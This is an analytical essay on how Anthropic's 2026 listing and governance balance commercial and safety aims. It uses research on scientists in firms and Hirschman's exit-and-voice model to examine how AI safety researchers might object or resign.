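The market logic is central. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace of $16.96 billion a quarter. The company has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it is in no immediate danger, but it can meet the later commitments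 only if sales keep growing fast or investors and lenders keep supplying money. Customers also have some power. Five of them accounted for a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, newmoney reports.

The mission is central on paper too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, has duties to the people its conduct affects. The company did not think this was enough, because the legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders therefore added the trust, which elects most of the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust started with one director out of five and gained more as time passed or as the company reached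 fundraising milestones, so that new money would strengthen the trust as well as the investors.

It is less certain how far the mission shapes everyday decisions. The capitalized term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the preliminary prospectus, according to the sceptical L.A. Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but such a count is weak evidence. The division of computing power is a better measure because computing power is scarce. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. One week is thin evidence, and safety work may need less computing than training does. If that figure is typical, one could argue that safety is a minor logic at Anthropic, which would make the company estranged or dominant.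 The board's structure and the company's willingness to restrict some products suggest otherwise, so the more plausible readings are contested and aligned.

#### The aligned reading

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic claims a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It argues that safety research needs access to the most powerful models, that only a commercially successful company can afford to build them, and that customers prefer models they can trust. The company also presents its mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented people, according to newmoney. Investors agree, at least in public. In a statement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Neil Mehta of the investment firm Greenoaks says he has rarely seen culture, mission and commercial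 momentum reinforce one another so completely.

If this is right, Besharov and Smith would expect minimal conflict. But everyone quoted was selling the shares or already owned some. The argument is also about averages, and safety may help sales in most months but still hurt them in the week when a rival launches a better model before Anthropic's own is ready.

#### The contested reading

The same prospectus contains evidence for the opposite reading. Anthropic warns that its arrangements could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests in both the short and long term, The Straits Times reports. Pursuing the public purpose could mean delaying or giving up opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Anthropic also says that it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety work whose returns are unclear. Axios suggested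 before the listing that the duty to the public could lead some investors to mark down the stock, which they would have no reason to do if they thought safety and profit always aligned.

Like most warnings in a prospectus, these probably exaggerate the conflict, while the sales pitch plays it down. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes a deeper difficulty, which it calls a paradox. Anthropic believes that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer, and also that more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. Employees can accept both statements and still disagree about whether the next model is worth the risk.

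The factors on the grid mostly favour the contested reading. Several outside parties have power over Anthropic, and they want different things. Many of its researchers have friends and allies in the safety movement, which sustains a standard the company doesn't control. But the people who build a model and those who test it depend on each other to release it, and the company recruits for commitment to a shared mission. Anthropic most likely falls between the two cells, aligned on what to build and whom to hire, and contested on when to release a model and how fast to move on to the next.

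### Would Anthropic break up?

Pache and Santos would first ask whether the conflict is over means or ends. Officially, it is over means, because growth is supposed to serve the mission. Most arguments about testing time or computing budgets are also over means. But for some employees, who doubt that anyone should build much more powerful AI at the present pace, the conflict is over ends. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself and a claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. He also concludes that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. An employee who wants it to slow down even if its rivals don't is therefore objecting to the plan itself, and an extra month of testing would not satisfy her.

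Inside Anthropic, the safety side has visible members, including the colleagues who backed Jacob Coxon's criticisms when he resigned. The market side is harder to identify as a group. Public shareholders cannot fill a board seat on their own, and the founders can outvote them. The market side's most likely members are employees with shares, since the listing was set to make thousands of people, from researchers to administrative staff, millionaires on paper, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). But many of these employees may also want a slower AI race, which probably delays the formation of camps. No published evidence shows organized safety and profit groups at Anthropic, though outsiders would be slow to learn of them.

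Anthropic's founders designed the balance of power in detail. The Tech Portal counts four of the seven directors as the trust's. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives a finer breakdown, in which the trust elects three directors by itself and the founders can decide the election of three more with their 50.1 per cent of the vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. The Tech Portal probably counts this seventh director as the trust's, which would make the two counts agree. On the finer count, a dispute between the founders and the trust could divide the board three against three, leaving the deciding vote to a director both sides had accepted.

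Such a dispute would come close to the combination that Pache and Santos warn about, though it would set two guardians of the mission against each other rather than safety against profit. Two things make a breakup less likely. First, the seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and each has one vote on how to use their joint share, so they can always reach a majority as long as all seven remain and vote. Second, if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the outcome of a dispute between the founders and the trust would depend on whether the employees supported the founders.

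The trust also has limits that the board count does not show. NDTV Profit notes that it can dismiss the chief executive only through the directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in a report carried by HeadTopics that the trust can hold the company to account on safety only up to a point. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not a safety body. If he is right, a trust that defended the mission might still side with the founders on whether a model was safe enough.

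So the model does not predict that Anthropic will break up soon. Most of its disputes concern means, the same people often hold the rival aims, and the founders hold most of the power. The prediction would change if the founders divided among themselves or lost the staff's support, and it would also change as founders retire. Once most of them have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and the trust will still choose the majority. The founders will then no longer be there to settle a dispute between the trust and the shareholders.

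### The Compartamos comparison

Pache and Santos open their article with the 2007 stock market listing of Compartamos, a Mexican bank that had started as a nonprofit lender to poor women. Its owners sold about 30 per cent of the shares for more than $450 million. The bank charged borrowers close to 100 per cent interest a year, including tax, and critics, including the small-loan pioneer Muhammad Yunus, accused it of getting rich on the people it was supposed to help. Its defenders answered that high profits would attract private money to the business and bring loans to many more poor people.

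Anthropic makes the same kind of defence, that commercial success is a means to the mission, and the more of it the better. Neither claim is absurd, but the people making each one also profit from it, so both need outside evidence, such as the interest rates that borrowers paid in the years after the listing.

All the shares sold in the Compartamos listing came from existing owners, so the bank received nothing to lend, whereas most of the shares sold in Anthropic's listing were new, and the proceeds can pay for computing. Anthropic's founders sold just over 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of the offering, worth around $1.9 billion at the offer price. The founders have promised to give 80 per cent of their wealth to charity. It would be odd to treat a sale of this size as proof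 that they had changed their aims, though a cynic could still ask why they sold any.

Compartamos survived the criticism and kept growing. Pache and Santos's model suggests one reason is that most of its loudest critics were outside the bank and could not stop a decision. Anthropic's critics include its own researchers, whom it would struggle to replace. A listing that draws the same criticism could therefore do more damage inside Anthropic than Compartamos's listing did inside the bank.

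### Telling the two readings apart

The best test is to track who takes which side across a series of decisions. If Anthropic is contested, the same people should side with each other on release dates, customers and computing budgets. If it is aligned, the sides should change with the technical facts, so that an engineer who wanted one launch delayed would argue for the next. Only people inside the company could compile this record.

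Spending is easier to follow from outside. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 after a profit in the second. If safety and commerce reinforce each other, the share of computing given to safety should hold up in lean quarters, since cutting it would hurt sales. If the share fell amid loud protests, that would suggest the company's aims were contested, but a fall without protest would be a worse sign for the mission, because it would suggest that safety had become peripheral and that its supporters had gone quiet or left. A single week in July is not a baseline, so Anthropic would need to publish the share regularly, using a constant definition, for this test to work.

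Prices could also help show whether safety and commercial aims align, since customers who want safe models should be willing to pay more for them, or at least to wait. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and its business customers stayed, that would be better evidence that the aims align than any statement from an investor. If those customers moved to a rival within weeks, managers would learn that the aims conflict, even if they had told the market otherwise.

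A dispute over the trust's choice of director would be the clearest sign of a split over aims, though perhaps the rarest. If the trustees and founders shared the same aims, the trustees would seldom need to choose a director whom the founders opposed. If the trust nominated such a person for the seventh seat and the founders' committee refused consent, the two sides would already be disagreeing about more than means, in the one part of the company where they have nearly equal power.

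## Scientists in commercial firms: professional and commercial subcultures

Pache and Santos's model depends on groups inside an organization that represent rival aims. In companies that depend on research, sociologists have usually expected these groups to be scientists, who hold standards they learned in universities, and managers, who have a duty to make money. This view developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Later surveys show much more overlap between the two groups, and frontier labs complicate the division further by making some of their scientists rich shareholders.

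### Cosmopolitans and locals

In 1957 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner published a study of the staff of a small American college that distinguished cosmopolitans from locals. Cosmopolitans had little loyalty to the college, were strongly committed to their specialism and looked to colleagues elsewhere for approval. Locals were loyal to the college, less committed to a specialism and looked to people on campus for approval. Gouldner called these latent roles because, unlike manifest roles such as professor or dean, they are not positions that a college hires people to fill. According to *Manifest & Latent Roles*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, his article sometimes blurs the line between latent and manifest roles.

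In a second article, in 1958, Gouldner divided the locals further. The "dedicated" care about the integrity of the organization's values, while the "true bureaucrats" care about its security. An employee who accuses her lab of abandoning its mission may therefore be a dedicated local rather than a cosmopolitan with loyalties elsewhere. If she quarrels with a finance executive who fears that the company will run out of money, both are defending the organization.

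Glaser (1963) argued that highly motivated scientists can be both cosmopolitan (committed to their profession) and local (committed to their employer). This happens when the organization's goal resembles that of science, but separate camps form when the two goals conflict. Frontier labs often meet this condition for dual commitment because a better model is both a research result and a product. The goals conflict when publishing a discovery would make its author famous but give the method to a rival.

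### Kornhauser's four strains

*Scientists in industry* (Kornhauser, 1962) describes four strains between scientists and the firms that employ them. The first is over goals, since scientists want to add to knowledge and firms want something to sell. The second is over control, since scientists accept the judgement of their peers and firms give orders through managers. The third is over rewards, since scientists seek esteem in their field and firms offer promotion. The fourth is over influence, since both want a say in what happens to the results, including whether the firm uses a discovery and for what.

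Kornhauser expected firms and scientists to adapt to each other. Firms separated research units from product development, chose scientists to supervise scientists, and let researchers publish and attend conferences. Some created a second career ladder so that good researchers could gain rank and pay without becoming managers. Scientists learned to choose problems useful to the firm. Kornhauser thought some remaining tension was healthier than a research unit cut off from the business or absorbed by it. Later advice to managers was similar. *The Management of Scientific Manpower* recommends favoring frequent discussion and colleagues' authority over formal direction. Von Glinow, in *Incentives for Controlling the Performance of High Technology and Professional Employees*, notes that some organizations redesigned evaluation and control to suit what highly skilled staff expected.

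Frontier labs have gone much further than this on rewards. On control, *Job Design and Conflict* describes two kinds of freedom that Lotte Bailyn identified in 1984. Strategic autonomy is the freedom to set one's own research agenda, and operational autonomy is the freedom to decide how to carry it out. An AI researcher probably has plenty of operational autonomy, but her strategic autonomy depends on computing power. An idea that needs ten thousand chips for a month needs an executive's approval, even if her colleagues admire it.

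The strain over influence has grown the most. The researchers in Curi's account clash with executives over safety, regulation and government contracts. Firms can relieve the other strains with money, titles or free time for research, but these do little for someone who thinks the company is using her work dangerously.

### Occupational communities

Van Maanen and Barley (1982), in *Occupational Communities*, a report that appeared as a book chapter in 1984, start from the occupation instead of the employer. To a researcher who studies organizations, a man who repairs cars at Joe's Garage is an employee. He may think of himself as a mechanic, and he would still be one at any other garage. An occupational community is a group of people who:

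- consider themselves to do the same sort of work
- identify with that work
- share values that apply to it and extend beyond it
- mix their working and social lives

The members of an occupational community decide who belongs to it, and outsiders often draw the boundary in the wrong place. Van Maanen and Barley describe two groups of traditional fishermen in Gloucester, Massachusetts, who neither work together nor socialize. Van Maanen and Barley think much of the research on cosmopolitans and locals went wrong by misplacing such boundaries, for instance by confusing industrial scientists with industrial engineers. Outsiders can easily make the same mistake with AI researchers. Those who make models more capable and those who test them for danger may have the same job title and degrees but regard each other as doing different work.

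People identify strongly with an occupation when it is dangerous, when it demands scarce skills, or when they feel responsible for others' safety. High-steel ironworkers depend on one another when they work on open girders, and locomotive engineers set themselves apart because passengers' lives depend on them. AI safety staff have scarce skills and a strong sense of responsibility, but they believe the danger threatens everyone, not just those who do the job.

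Members of occupational communities want to decide for themselves who belongs and how to judge the work, which Van Maanen and Barley call self-control. Conduct that a manager sees as disobedience may therefore be correct by the standards of the occupation. A tester who refuses to approve a hurried evaluation annoys managers by holding up the release, but her peers consider her a good tester. How long she can hold out depends partly on whether she could find similar work elsewhere, because members with few alternatives have to bend their standards to suit the employer.

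### Enhancing, orthogonal and countercultural groups

Joanne Martin and Caren Siehl objected in 1983 to the idea that an organization has a single culture that serves its top managers. They distinguished three kinds of subculture by how their values relate to the dominant ones. Members of an enhancing subculture hold the dominant values more fervently than everyone else. Members of an orthogonal subculture accept those values and add unrelated ones of their own. Members of a counterculture reject some of the dominant values. Martin and Siehl's example of a counterculture was John DeLorean's division of General Motors, which he ran on values that openly challenged the company's dominant culture of loyalty and teamwork. They thought countercultures were most likely to arise in a strongly centralized organization that has given some of its units a lot of freedom.

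At a frontier lab, researchers who share the company's aims and also admire elegant mathematics would be an orthogonal subculture. A safety team that takes the company's mission statement more literally than the executives do would be an enhancing subculture. A group that thinks nobody should build the next model would be a counterculture. Google DeepMind comes closest to the conditions at General Motors because it is a research division with its own history inside a much larger corporation.

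An enhancing subculture can become a counterculture even if its values stay the same. Suppose a lab promises to delay any model that fails a safety test, and its safety team believes in the promise more firmly than anyone else there. If the company later drops the promise to keep up with a rival, the team's values now oppose the dominant ones. Executives will say that the team has become difficult, while its members will say that the company has changed. Because the members already agree with one another and now feel betrayed, they could easily become a faction.

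### What scientists give up in order to publish

If scientists hold values that firms don't share, they should accept lower salaries to work by them. Stern (2004) tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* by comparing the job offers that each of a group of postdoctoral biologists had received. Comparing salaries across different people would be misleading, because the best scientists tend to attract both the highest offers and the most freedom. In the working-paper version, firms that let their staff publish offered 25 per cent less on average. The difference remained when only non-academic offers were included, but disappeared when offers were compared across different people.

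This supports the classic account in one respect, because scientists value publishing and firms have to pay them more to give it up. But it also undermines the idea of two camps, since some firms allow publishing and pay lower salaries in return, and scientists choose between these firms and those that restrict it.

Sauermann and Stephan (2013), in *Conflicting Logics?*, examined the overlap directly with a 2003 US government survey. Their sample contained 5,018 research-active scientists with doctorates, 1,831 in industry and 3,187 in academia, who all answered the same questions.

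| Measure | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly basic research | 6% | 70% |
| Mainly applied research | 58% | 28% |
| Mainly development | 36% | 2% |
| "Very satisfied" with their independence | 51% | 78% |
| Rate independence "very important" | 61% | 81% |
| Rate salary "very important" | 47% | 37% |
| At least one journal article in five years | 62% | 92% |
| At least one patent application in five years | 50% | 16% |
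| Average base salary | $106,081 | $81,326 |

The kind of work differs sharply between academia and industry, but scientists' attitudes and freedom differ much less. Half of the industrial scientists were very satisfied with their independence, and most had published. Sauermann and Stephan conclude that researchers who assume conflicting logics overstate the gap between the sectors and overlook variety within each. For instance, scientists had less independence in larger firms than in smaller ones, and academics off the tenure track had less than their tenured colleagues. Still, considerable gaps remained even among scientists who did the same type of research, so the classic account exaggerates a real difference.

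The working paper *A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2011) helps explain the remaining gap in attitudes. Among scientists who had graduated within the previous three years, 74 per cent of academics and 60 per cent of those in industry rated independence very important. A difference this early in their careers suggests that attitudes differ because people choose the sector that suits them, not only because employers change them afterwards. A firm's research staff may therefore be calm because scientists who would have objected never applied.

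Sauermann and Stephan also found that scientists with higher salaries tended to be more satisfied with their independence, which seems to contradict Stern. They warn against that conclusion because their survey could not separate the effect of ability. The survey also measured satisfaction with independence rather than independence itself, and a scientist could meet its publishing threshold of one article in five years while keeping every valuable result secret. Their sample and Stern's provide little evidence about computer scientists, who might trade pay against freedom quite differently.

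### What counts as good conduct for an AI researcher

Many of the labs began as idealistic research groups that prized openness and collaboration, as Curi notes, and publishing was part of that. Publishing has since become harder. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. Labs seldom disclose their publication rules, so outsiders can only partly tell how strict they were by 2026.

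Researchers' freedom to express opinions has narrowed less than their freedom to publish, despite the firings at OpenAI, so a researcher may be freer to call her employer reckless than to explain how its model works. Industrial scientists were usually in the opposite position. They could often publish a harmless result but would have hesitated to attack the firm in a newspaper. The change also affects what professional standards cover, since a safety researcher may feel bound to speak up about a danger while withholding the method behind it.

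*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how lab staff differ from academics. It is based on interviews about the prospect that AI systems will take over AI research and then improve themselves. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part. Of the 25 interviewed, seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

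All seven of the frontier company staff had thought about this prospect and said they regularly discussed it at work, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics had often given it little thought. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas.

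The interviewees gave several explanations. Lab staff said they had watched confident predictions of failure turn out wrong. An academic described scepticism as part of university culture, where a person who doesn't criticize seems uninformed. Some participants pointed out that believers move from universities to the labs, and sceptics added that labs answer to investors, which gives them reason to exaggerate. These explanations are compatible, and the interviews can't show which matters most.

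The older theories may not fit AI lab researchers well. Gouldner's cosmopolitans look outside their employer for approval, and Kornhauser's scientists brought university standards into the firm. But some lab researchers think little of academic judgement on the question they care about most, the dangers of AI. One found academics less informed about it than many politicians or members of the public. The researchers' outside peers are more likely to work at a rival lab than at a university. The leaders who encouraged talk about the dangers also ran the business, so scientists and managers were not on opposite sides of this subject.

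The evidence is thin for such a large conclusion. Field and colleagues did not sample at random, and 157 of the people they invited did not take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. This probably favoured people already worried about AI. Only one researcher devised the categories, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the published comparisons. The counts also vary. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable AI models to themselves, but the paper's summary gives 17 of 25 for a similar expectation. Above all, the paper identifies the seven frontier staff only as "research scientist", so readers cannot tell whether those who work on safety differed from the rest, which is where a boundary inside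 a lab is most likely.

### The safety researcher who owns shares

Pay has changed the contrast between scientist and firm more than publication rules have. Curi reports that competition for talent in 2025 pushed the pay packages of a few elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars and gave them a great deal of power over their employers. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep such people. In Stern's terms, the most sought-after researchers may get both high pay and freedom of speech. They may still be giving up some pay for that freedom, because the lab might have paid them even more to keep quiet. Measuring the difference would require two offers to the same person, one with that freedom and one without.

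Unlike a salary, shares change in value with the company's decisions. Suppose a safety researcher owns $10 million of her lab's shares, which she is free to sell, and has to advise on whether to release a model. She thinks it needs three more months of testing, and expects a delay to cut the share price by 5 per cent. If the lab followed her advice, she would expect to lose $500,000. Publishing a method that reduced the company's value by 0.1 per cent would cost her only $10,000. Share ownership therefore affects disputes over releases, where outsiders most need her judgement, much more than disputes over papers.

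There are good reasons to think that a safety researcher with $10 million in her employer's shares would still give an honest opinion of a model's safety. She can sell the shares, resign and live on the proceeds, so her employer has less hold over her than over a colleague with a mortgage and no savings. Her reputation among safety researchers at other labs may also matter more to her than another half million dollars. She would lose money if the model caused a scandal, so she also has a financial reason to be cautious. But she can lose at most $10 million on the shares, while the harm to everyone else could be far larger. The shares therefore give her no extra reason to fear the much worse accidents that safety researchers worry about most.

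A researcher is less free to leave if most of her shares have not yet vested, because she would forfeit the unvested ones. Van Maanen and Barley describe such "golden handcuffs" as ties to the organization and its reward system, which make control over one's work matter less. The researcher has a large stake in the company's share price but little of the independence that wealth would give her.

None of the classic theories fits well a scientist who owns a stake in the company she works for. She looks to outside peers yet is strongly attached to her employer, a combination that fits Gouldner's scheme poorly but does fit Glaser's dual orientation. The strain over incentives that Kornhauser described seems to disappear, but only because the company has given her an owner's interest. In Curi's account, some of the best-paid scientists are also among the most outspoken, so money doesn't silence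 everyone. But such an account would leave out anyone whom money did silence, and nobody knows what the outspoken scientists would say if they owned nothing.

A better test of whether shareholdings affect safety advice would compare the release advice that staff with large and small holdings give on the same models, or the advice that the same people give before and after a large grant. Rules generally stop auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, to avoid this conflict of interest. A lab could likewise pay the people who approve releases in cash or in a broad fund, but shares can also carry votes, so safety staff who gave them up could lose a little formal power.

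### Is AI safety research a profession?

The traditional test of a profession, as Van Maanen and Barley summarize it, has four parts: a body of knowledge that newcomers learn through systematic training, an association that certifies practitioners, public recognition of the occupation's authority, and an ethic of service set down in a code. AI safety research meets these unevenly. Its ethic of service is strong, though no single code binds its members. It has methods for testing models and examining how they work internally, and training programmes that teach these methods, but no agreed curriculum or examination. Participants in Field and colleagues' study, who were not all safety researchers, disagreed about whether fixed limits on dangerous AI research are a good idea. Governments and journalists consult safety researchers, but usually alongside other experts who disagree with them.

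The comparison with professions such as medicine fails completely on licensing and discipline, because AI researchers have no licensing association. When OpenAI fired three employees, it acted as an employer. No panel of their peers had to decide whether they had behaved badly, and a rival could hire them, whereas a doctor who loses her licence can't practise at another hospital.

Van Maanen and Barley would not put much weight on the checklist. They argue that such lists repeat what professions claim about themselves, and cite research that casts doubt on how far doctors police one another. In their view, established professions differ from other occupations mostly because the state protects their control over their own work. They name four things that affect how much control an occupation has: whether its members serve managers from outside it, how widely its knowledge is spread, how its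 market is structured, and how much the state supports it.

Safety researchers at AI labs are in a weak professional position in four respects. Most of them work for the companies whose products they judge. Much of their knowledge is available to anyone who reads the papers. Only a few companies can give them access to the most powerful models, so researchers who need that access have few employers to choose from. No government requires a lab to get a qualified safety researcher's approval before it releases a model, though a building may require an engineer's.

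Their bargaining power comes from scarcity instead, which is less secure than a licence. Van Maanen and Barley describe computer programmers in a Scottish firm who kept their own customs for years because nobody else understood the machine. Programming became less mysterious as more people learned it. AI researchers could lose their scarcity faster, since their own products may learn the work. Participants raised the loss of jobs or human relevance in six of Field and colleagues' interviews, and one professor expected that companies would no longer need so many researchers. If that happened, safety staff would have no licence to protect them.

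## Exit: Hirschman's model and resignations from AI labs

An AI researcher who thinks a release is reckless has no legal power to stop it. She can complain, put up with it or resign. Hirschman compared these responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms, organizations and states decline and what makes them recover. It covers shoppers who change brands and citizens who emigrate as well as employees who quit.

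Exit is leaving an organization in response to its decline or to disagreement with it. Voice is trying to change the organization, through anything from private grumbling to public protest. Loyalty is an attachment that makes a member put off exit and sometimes turn to voice. A member can leave quickly and without anyone else's agreement, but managers learn from the exit only that something is wrong. They can learn what is wrong through voice, which takes the member time and effort and sometimes ends a career.

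### Who leaves first

The book grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's state railway. Lorries competed with it even for peanuts, a bulky crop that had to travel about 800 miles to the ports, yet the railway did not improve. Hirschman argued that the lorries had taken the customers who would have complained the loudest. Losing them did not worry the managers either, because the government covered the railway's losses.

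When a product gets worse, the first customers to leave may be those who valued its quality most, provided they can find something better and are willing to pay for it, whereas a price rise first drives away those who barely thought the product worth the old price. Hirschman's example is a public school that gets worse. The parents who care most about education, and who would have pressed the head teacher to do something, move their children to private schools. Easy exit thus weakens voice by removing the people most likely to use it.

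Hirschman's argument depends on a better alternative being available. If the worried researchers at one lab believe that a rival is more careful, they can go there. If they already work at the lab they consider the most careful, they have nowhere better to build frontier models, and Hirschman would expect more of them to stay and argue.

### When a threat to leave works

Hirschman also thought that exit could strengthen voice. The option of leaving makes members less willing to complain, but it gives their complaints more force because managers could lose them.

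The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder turned this idea into a game. An organization takes away something worth 1 to a member and gains 1 by doing so. She can leave, accept the loss, or complain, which lowers her payoff by *c*. If she complains, the organization can give the thing back or ignore her, and if it ignores her, she can leave or stay. Leaving is worth *E* to her, staying with the loss is worth 0, and her staying is worth *L* to the organization.

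If *E* is negative, she will stay even when her managers ignore her. The organization then gets 1 + *L* by ignoring her and only *L* by giving way, so it ignores her. If *E* is positive, she will leave when ignored. The organization then gets 1 by ignoring her and *L* by giving way, so it gives way only if *L* is greater than 1. A complaint works only if she would leave and the organization values keeping her more than keeping what it took. Even then, she will complain only if 1 − *c* is greater than *E*, since otherwise she does better by leaving without complaining.

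A star researcher with offers from three rivals meets both conditions. A policy writer whom the lab could replace in a month does not meet the condition on *L*. In the model, *E* is negative for safety staff who believe that the lab would be more dangerous without them, so an executive who knows this can ignore them with little risk of losing them.

The game assumes that both sides know all the numbers. If they did, the organization would never take something it would have to return. Open quarrels arise when one side misjudges the other. An executive may not know how close a researcher is to leaving, and the researcher may not know how badly the lab needs her.

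### Harms that follow the leaver

Hirschman pointed out that some harms reach people whether or not they belong to the organization that causes them. A shopper who stops buying a bad toaster is rid of it, but parents who pay for a private school still live in a town where the public school teaches most of the children. A member who leaves an organization that causes such a public harm still suffers from it, even though she no longer helps to produce it.

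A researcher who resigns because she fears an AI catastrophe is still exposed to that risk after she leaves. She loses her access to the models and her seat in meetings, and her departure changes the risk only as much as it changes the lab. Hirschman concluded that people in this position have reason to hesitate before leaving, and that if they do leave, they should resign in protest and fight the organization from outside. By contrast, someone who quits because a lab put advertisements in its chatbot can avoid the advertisements by no longer using the chatbot, though other people will still see them.

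### Neglect, noisy exits and East Germany

Hirschman's three terms leave out the employee who stays, says nothing and stops trying. Dan Farrell added this response in 1983, calling it neglect, after analysing how people judged the similarity of various reactions to a bad job. The reactions differed in whether they were active or passive, and constructive or destructive. Voice is active and constructive, exit is active and destructive, loyalty is passive and constructive, and neglect is passive and destructive. "Destructive" refers to the effect on the employee's relationship with the employer, so a resignation can count as destructive even if it benefits society.

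Neglect would be particularly hard to spot in a lab's safety work. A tester who no longer believes anyone reads her evaluations might still run them on time and write them up neatly, but stop looking for failures that nobody had thought to test for.

In a 1988 study, Caryl Rusbult, Farrell and two colleagues tested what leads employees to exit, voice, loyalty or neglect. Employees who had been satisfied before the trouble started, and who had invested a lot in the job, tended towards voice or loyalty. Those with less satisfaction and investment tended towards exit or neglect. Good alternatives elsewhere encouraged both exit and voice. This supports Hirschman's view that a way out gives people the confidence to complain, and counts against the simple rule that more exit means less voice. The study did not cover AI researchers, whose alternatives are unusually good.

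The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had merged two separate choices, whether to stay or leave and whether to speak or keep quiet. A member can combine these in four ways, and the writer of a public resignation letter both leaves and speaks. Barry also noted that voice has a collective action problem. If one employee's complaint gets a dangerous project cancelled, everyone benefits but she alone has annoyed the boss, so each employee has a reason to wait for someone else to complain. He also suspected that Hirschman's concept of loyalty mostly served to account for people whose behaviour the rest of the theory failed to predict.

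After the events in East Germany, Hirschman accepted in a 1993 article that exit and voice could work together. For decades they had mostly worked against each other there. Well over two million people moved to the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and it later got rid of some of its most troublesome critics by letting them leave or forcing them out. Opposition at home stayed weaker than in Poland. Then in 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans left by the tens of thousands. In Leipzig, some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to get out, and others answered that they were staying. Within weeks the crowds had grown from about a thousand to hundreds of thousands.

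Hirschman argued that departures from East Germany had become too numerous and too visible to remain private decisions. They alarmed people who had no wish to leave, including some who had been loyal to the state, and gave them a reason to demand change. He developed this explanation after the event, and the Soviet Union's unwillingness to send in troops also mattered a great deal. But the case suggests the testable idea that quiet departures weaken voice, while conspicuous ones can prompt it.

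### One employee's decision

All the numbers in this example and the next are invented. A safety researcher learns that her lab plans to skip a month of tests. She has $2 million in unvested shares, which she will lose if she resigns or the lab fires her, and she could find an equally well-paid job within a week. She estimates that skipping the tests will cause an average of $100 million in harm to other people. She counts a dollar of harm to other people as ten cents of her own money, so stopping the plan is worth $10 million to her.

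She thinks speaking up inside the lab has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the plan and a 15 per cent chance of losing her the job. She gives a public resignation a 4 per cent chance of stopping it. She gives a threat to resign a 25 per cent chance if the executives believe her. If they don't give way, she resigns, which adds 3 percentage points.

| Choice | Chance of stopping the plan | Worth to her | Expected loss of shares | Net result |
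|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Speak up | 10% | $1.0 million | $0.3 million | +$0.7 million |
| Resign in public | 4% | $0.4 million | $2.0 million | −$1.6 million |
| Threaten to resign, and do it if ignored | 28% | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | +$1.3 million |

The executives have no reason to believe the threat, although it looks like her best choice. If they ignored her, resigning would leave her $1.6 million worse off than staying, so she would probably stay, and anyone who knows what she owns can work this out. If her shares had already vested, resigning would be worth $0.4 million to her and the threat would be believable. Unvested shares therefore weaken her voice even if she never considers keeping quiet.

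Having the shares at stake also raises the chance of success that a public resignation would need to be as good as speaking up, from 10 per cent to 27 per cent.

If she expects ten times as much harm, speaking up is worth $9.7 million to her, resigning $2 million and silence nothing. Her threat to resign becomes believable, because she would now rather resign than lose the argument and stay. A resignation would need about a 12 per cent chance of success to match speaking up, close to the figure for someone with no shares. For a researcher who expects a catastrophe, $2 million hardly matters, and the choice depends on which course is more likely to work. Nobody knows these probabilities, and people tend to overestimate the chances of the course they already prefer. The example also leaves out later decisions, such as objecting again next year if she stays.

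### A team of a hundred

Suppose ten members of a hundred-person team are very worried about the next release and will object whatever anyone else does. Another thirty are somewhat worried and will object only if at least five colleagues already have. The other sixty are not worried. The lab will delay the release if a quarter of the team objects.

With everyone present, the ten object, the thirty join them, and the lab delays. If the ten most worried people leave, the team loses only a tenth of its members, but nobody objects first, so the thirty stay silent even though their views haven't changed. If only five of the ten leave, the other five are enough to bring in the thirty, and 35 of the remaining 95 people object, but if a sixth leaves, only the remaining four object. If ten members chosen at random left instead, about nine of the very worried would still be there and the lab would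 still delay.

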